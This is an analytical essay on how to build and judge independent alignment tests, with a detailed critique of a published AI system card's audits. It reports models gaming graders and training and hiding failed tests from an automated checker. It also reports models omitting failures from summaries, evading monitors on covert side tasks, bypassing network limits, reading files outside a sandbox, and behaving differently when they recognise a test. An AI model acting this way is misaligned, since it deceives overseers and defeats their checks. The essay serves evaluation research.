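These objections mainly concern whether an evaluator will report bad news, not whether its items share the teacher's mistakes. An accounting firm with no ties to Anthropic could ask Claude to write the whole test, while a METR researcher with friends at Anthropic could write scenes that Claude never would. But people who work in the same offices and read the same papers may also share ideas about what misbehaviour looks like. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it overlooks could go untested at both.

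### Doubts about outside items

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes, so adding another model helps less than adding an unrelated author would. At a correlation of 0.5, five authors reduce error only as much as 1.7 unrelated ones would. This is a good reason to include sources other than models. Other models are still useful because they are inexpensive to use, and even correlated authors reduce the error from 6.1 to 4.8 points in the example.

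Human authors make mistakes as well. A lawyer may insist on disclosures that no buyer would want, and a programmer may forget to say which checks failed. The developer can have two people separately mark each item's possible replies and set aside the items on which they disagree, but it shouldn't simply delete them. If experts disagree about whether a reply is honest, the student's answers are worth reporting separately, with both views of what honesty requires.

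Outside authors may write items that don't test what the training was for. If the developer trained the student to admit to failed checks and the outside items are all about medicine, scores might stay flat despite a real improvement. Outside authors should therefore receive the blueprint and the definition of honesty, but not the teacher's items or dialogues.

Items can also lose their independence once they are public, because they may end up in the training data of the next student or teacher model. Keeping items secret prevents this but makes the test hard for outsiders to check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that nobody can assess a benchmark's validity without the items, the models' responses and the scores, and calls for releasing them as standard practice. A developer can meet both needs by keeping some items secret while they are in use,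 then publishing them with the responses when it retires them.

### Mixing the sources and reporting the results

Suppose the developer can afford 1,000 independent items in addition to the teacher's 1,000. It could proceed like this:

1. Fix the blueprint and the number of items for each cell before anyone writes.
2. Choose five sources whose mistakes have different origins, for instance working professionals, two models from families with no known link to the teacher, real sessions and incidents, and tasks with checkable outcomes. A model and its successor count as one source.
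3. Get 200 items from each. Every source should cover as many cells as it can, so that differences between sources don't merely reflect different topics.
4. Have someone other than the scene's author check each marking rule.
5. Before testing any student, draw 40 items at random from each source and lock them away as a secret set of 200.
6. Use several auditors and judges, leave the teacher out of both roles, and record which model did what.
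7. Report the pass rate for each source, then the average over the independent ones.

The results might look like this once the developer has used all the items, including the secret ones:

| Source | Items | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1,000 | 96% |
| Working professionals | 200 | 84% |
| Model from family A | 200 | 89% |
| Model from family B | 200 | 90% |
| Real sessions and incidents | 200 | 81% |
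| Checkable tasks | 200 | 86% |

The independent sources average 86%. Pooling all 2,000 items would give 91% and hide the gap. The five pass rates have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.7 / √5, or about 1.65 points. With only five sources, the 95% margin is 2.78 standard errors, or about 4.6 points either way. Treating the 1,000 items as unrelated would give a margin of 2.2 points.

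In the separate rows, the student did better on both models' items than on those from any other independent source, which may mean the models share some of the teacher's mistakes. The professionals may instead have written harder scenes. To check, the developer should compare the sources cell by cell and give the same items to students of other teachers. It should not give a source less weight just because its results differ from the rest.

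Someone outside the training team should hold the secret set and log every use. Using a commercial model as the judge would give its company a copy of the items, so the holder should use a model that runs on its own computers, which SimpleAudit supports. If the student passes 92% of the 800 open items and 85% of the 200 secret ones, the gap is 7 points with a standard error of about 2.7. Both sets are random samples from the same sources, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the developer should check whether any open items were used in training.

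Repeated use of a secret test set can make its scores misleading even if the items never leak. Suppose the developer tests 20 checkpoints on the 200 secret items and releases the one with the highest score. If all 20 are equally honest, with a true pass rate of 90%, and the random errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will be about 94%. The developer should choose its checkpoint on the open items and run the secret set once, on the version it intends to release.

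## Applying the steps to the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.8

The honesty example is invented, but the same steps work on a published assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, describes the model's alignment tests in detail, and a critic examined their validity the following month. Unlike in the honesty example, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the models that tested Opus 4.8 also helped train it, so applying the steps also means working out which conclusions depend on that.

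### The claims

Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most measures of alignment and resembles Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. It also concludes that Opus 4.8 is the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of six measures. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 4.8 pursues dangerous goals across different situations. It rates the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its models as "very low", though higher than before Mythos Preview.

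The first two conclusions are comparisons, while the one about goals is that a failure is absent, and claims of that kind need the most evidence. The risk rating depends only partly on alignment tests, because it also depends on how well a model could misbehave unnoticed. When Anthropic instructed Opus 4.8 to carry out a harmful side task in secret, the model succeeded without raising a monitor's suspicion in just over 1% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 12% when the monitor could not. A flaw in the alignment tests would therefore weaken the support for the risk rating but not remove all of it.

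### Who supplied the training and the tests

The main test is the Petri-like behavioural audit mentioned earlier, with Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 as the auditors. Each ran all of the roughly 1,300 scenarios, which gave about 2,600 sessions. Anthropic also tested how well Opus 4.8 follows Claude's constitution . A record of origin for both tests has several gaps:

| Part | Training | Behavioural audit | Constitution test |
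|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of good behaviour | Constitution | Anthropic's definitions of several dozen behaviours | Constitution |
| Choice of situations | Undisclosed | Mostly people | Anthropic chose 40 topics, and an auditor model invented the scenes |
| Wording of each scene | Undisclosed | Mythos Preview and the Opus 4.7 variant | Auditor model, not named |
| Scoring of replies | Undisclosed | Claude models | Opus 4.7 |

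It is unclear which Claude models scored the audit. Anthropic's description mentions a separate judge without naming it, but according to the captions under the results, the two auditors scored the sessions. If the captions are right, the models that wrote the scenes also judged Opus 4.8's behavior in them. Xu and colleagues found more bias when the author of a test also scored it.

The larger gap is in the training column, because the models that generated training data are unnamed. If Opus 4.7 was one of them, it tested a model it had helped train, whereas if neither auditor was, Opus 4.8 was tested only by older relatives. The difference could matter a good deal, since Li and colleagues found much more preference leakage when the judge was the student's teacher than when it was only a relative, though their students were small models answering general questions.

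Anthropic says that none of the tests uses the same tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs as the training, so Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have passed by repeating replies it learned for scenarios in training. But a model can apply the same mistaken norm under different prompts. Many of the tests cover behaviour that the training didn't directly target, which implies that others cover behaviour it did.

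The constitution test deliberately uses the same definition of good behaviour as the training. Opus 4.7 was given the relevant passages of the constitution and scored about 1,000 conversations on 15 dimensions. Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied with the best model on all 15. This is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.8 follows the constitution as Opus 4.7 interprets it, but the test can't detect errors in the constitution or passages that both models misinterpret in the same way.

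### What the scenarios cover

The audit includes attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, routine work and open-ended exploration. Anthropic doesn't publish how many scenarios belong to each type, so readers can't compare the suite with a blueprint. It does give a count for one small but important group, the 23 scenarios that begin with real internal sessions in which a model had a particularly good opportunity to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. Even if Opus 4.8 behaved well in all 46 audits of these scenarios, its true failure rate in such situations could be as high as 6% with 95% confidence, or 12% if both auditors always got the same result from a scenario.

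Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview pointed out that no test specifically measured training-gaming, in which a model behaves in whatever way it thinks training will reward. This matters because in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. So a model from the same family can find an omission, although Anthropic first had to tell it not to read earlier reviews. Without that instruction, it produced nearly the same review as for Opus 4.7.

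In the test closest to the honesty example, Opus 4.8 must summarize a coding session that did not fully succeed, for example because some checks failed. Nobody asks whether anything went wrong, and some versions of the prompt praise the work. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but the percentages imply a drop of more than sevenfold. The sessions are short, however, and Anthropic says this kind of failure is most likely in long ones.

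### Who marked the replies

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7's biases may have affected the scores it gave on the constitution test, but doubts that they explain much of Opus 4.8's success. It cites the same kind of experiment that it ran on Mythos Preview, which tests whether a judge scores a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable favouritism.

But Opus 4.7, not Opus 4.8, graded the constitution test, and in the same experiment it showed a small but statistically significant bias towards Claude, of up to 0.4 points. A weaker model also wrote all the transcripts in that experiment, so it measures only the effect of the label, not any preference for Opus 4.8's style or any shared mistakes.

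A general bias towards Claude would matter less when Anthropic compares two Claude models, because it would raise both scores. The audit would understate how much Opus 4.8 had improved on Opus 4.7 if Opus 4.7 favoured itself in particular, and overstate it if Opus 4.7 favoured models it had helped to train.

The two auditors generally agreed. Changing the auditor never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This is a lenient standard, since a significant advantage could still disappear with the other auditor. Experts also read hundreds or thousands of transcripts and spent more than 100 hours on the whole investigation. Spending 100 hours on 1,000 transcripts would allow six minutes for each. Anthropic doesn't report how often these readers agreed with the judge. It also doesn't give results for individual scenarios, which outsiders would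 need to look for items that favour particular models.

Some of the smaller tests depend less on a judge's opinion. In one, the model had to trace a value through deliberately misleading code. Opus 4.8 always found the right answer, while Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time.

### Whether the behaviour carries over

Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely transcripts were to be tests. Opus 4.8 easily told the fully simulated audits apart from 89 real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic attributes this to subtle clues in model-written text. Opus 4.8 had more trouble with audits that continued real sessions on a working computer, but those transcripts consisted almost entirely of the original session.

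Measurements of the model's internal activity support the same conclusion. Simulated coding audits based on real sessions came closest to real use, but only about 30% of them showed as little sign of test recognition as the median real session. If the measurements did not differ between audits and real sessions, the figure would be about 50%.

When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition, Opus 4.8 more often deceived users, left out important facts and helped with misuse. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare. The evidence is hard to interpret because suppressing these patterns also made the model's writing worse, and suppressing unrelated patterns increased misbehaviour too, though by less. The audit still probably overstates Opus 4.8's honesty somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. The result casts less doubt on the claim that Opus 4.8 has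 no broad dangerous goals.

Pilot use gives more direct evidence because it involves real work. Anthropic monitored most internal traffic, including test sessions as well as ordinary tasks, and found attempts to get around a restriction on network access in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. In one case that a person writing honesty scenarios might never have thought of, an automated checker kept Opus 4.8 from stopping because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 concluded that the checker was wrong. The checker received only the most recent part of the transcript, so the model planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough successful results to push the failures out of that part.

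Monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. However, Anthropic's staff are not typical users, they had used Opus 4.8 less before release than Mythos Preview, and the monitoring may have missed some behavior.

### Tests from outside the company

Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran Petri with 346 seeds to compare Opus 4.8 with other developers' models. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the auditors, and both also served as judges, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 did better than the competing models and about as well as Mythos Preview or better. This is a useful check on the audit because models from three companies did the scoring. If Opus 4.7 gave Claude models an extra 0.4 points, the average of the three judges would rise by only about 0.13. But Anthropic reports only averages, so readers can't see whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini also ranked Opus 4.8 first.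 Petri also began as an Anthropic tool, which limits how independent its scenarios are.

The institute also tested whether an early version of Opus 4.8 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no spontaneous sabotage. When the researchers inserted the start of a sabotage attempt into the transcript, Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time, compared with 0% for Opus 4.7 and 7% for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.8 could tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, and the institute advised caution interpreting the results.

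Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in a simulated retail business, found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the misconduct that earlier Claude models had shown there. A plausible reason is that Anthropic left out training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, after finding that this training had contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 also ran the business less well and fell for scams more easily.

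MASK, a public benchmark by outside researchers, tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Opus 4.8 did better on it than Opus 4.7 but worse than Mythos Preview, which it beat on Anthropic's test of coding summaries. The two benchmarks cover different situations, so both rankings could be correct, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that Opus 4.8 is more honest than Mythos Preview.

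### The June critique and the best reply

The critic praised Anthropic's openness but argued that some conclusions were more confident than the methods justified, without claiming that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. One objection was to the use of evaluators from a single model family. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts for review and marked the constitution test, and a variant of it ran half of the audit. Models from one family tend to reason alike, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions and be weak evidence that the tests are valid. The critic also noted that the favouritism experiment controls only for the label, and recommended repeating the evaluations with more varied judges.

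The critic argued that the suppression experiment is a problem under either interpretation. If recognising a test makes Opus 4.8 more honest, the audit overstates its honesty in real use. If the effect came only from disturbing the model, the experiment can't measure the influence of test recognition, and Anthropic can no longer rely on it for reassurance.

The critic still objects that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses thoughts that it never writes down. Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was trying to exploit a grader in about 0.5% of sampled training episodes. The model wrote about satisfying a grader in 0.1%. These figures come from different methods and samples, and the 0.5% includes tasks that mentioned grading, so they don't show how much exploitation goes unwritten. In about 5% of episodes, the model's internal activity showed awareness of a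 grader that neither the task nor the model had mentioned, which is better evidence that written reasoning is incomplete.

The best reply to the objection about model families is that people wrote most of the scenarios, so the audit can still include situations that Claude models never think of. Outside testers also added other situations and judges from other companies, and pilot use added real tasks. The critic accepted that the outside tests narrow the problem.

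This addresses the worry about missing situations well, but it is less effective against the worry about mistaken norms. Whoever describes the scenario, a Claude model still writes the conversation, and the same model or another Claude model judges whether the behaviour was acceptable. Anthropic could check those judgements cheaply by having people and other companies' models score a sample of the existing audit transcripts.

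### The cards before and after

The audit of Mythos Preview, published in April, had nearly the same design. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside reader's summary, it had 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic described the training data in the same words and called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every measure. Mythos Preview then became one of the auditors of Opus 4.8. If the April audit missed a mistaken norm in Mythos Preview, that norm could have affected the May audit too.

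Later models continued to do well on the audit. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various measures, and Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5. But in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had also seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness to read files outside its test environment, which Anthropic considered a low-severity incident.

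Anthropic added measures of motivated reasoning and of sandbox escape, in which a model gets out of its restricted environment. It also discussed the audit's possible blind spots. During training, Anthropic had found that some tasks accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and that related cheating spread to tasks outside the training set. It removed the affected tasks from future training. These changes deal mainly with coverage and faults in training.

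By November, the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 gave more information about test recognition. Anthropic had relied on separate experiments for Opus 4.8, but for the newer models an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the audit transcripts themselves. This review produced the scores that cheema found hard to interpret. Mowshowitz noted that the training section did not change meaningfully.

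### The completed assessment

| Step | Evidence available | Evidence missing | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Separate conclusions about older models, competitors, goals and risk | How much the risk rating depends on each test | Comparisons between Claude models need the least further evidence |
| Shared origins | Largely handwritten scenarios; no reuse of training prompts, tools or detailed designs | Which models supplied training data, and how much concerned alignment | The tests do not simply repeat the training |
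| Coverage | About 1,300 scenarios, 23 of them built on real opportunities for sabotage | Counts by type, a test of training-gaming, more long sessions | No sign of broad dangerous goals in the situations tested |
| Marking | Two auditors that mostly agree, experts' reading, an experiment on favouritism | Scores by people and other companies' models on the same transcripts | By the standards of Claude judges, Opus 4.8 behaves better than Opus 4.7 |
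| Carry-over to real use | Recognition tests, the suppression experiment, monitoring of pilot use | Failure rates among ordinary users, and the size of the effect of recognition | Frequent, obvious misbehaviour in Anthropic's own use is unlikely |
| Independent items | Petri, the UK institute's sabotage tests, Andon Labs, MASK | Petri scores by auditor and judge; scenarios and marking both from outside | Opus 4.8 compares well with competitors on Petri, and outside tests of honesty support an improvement on Opus 4.7 |
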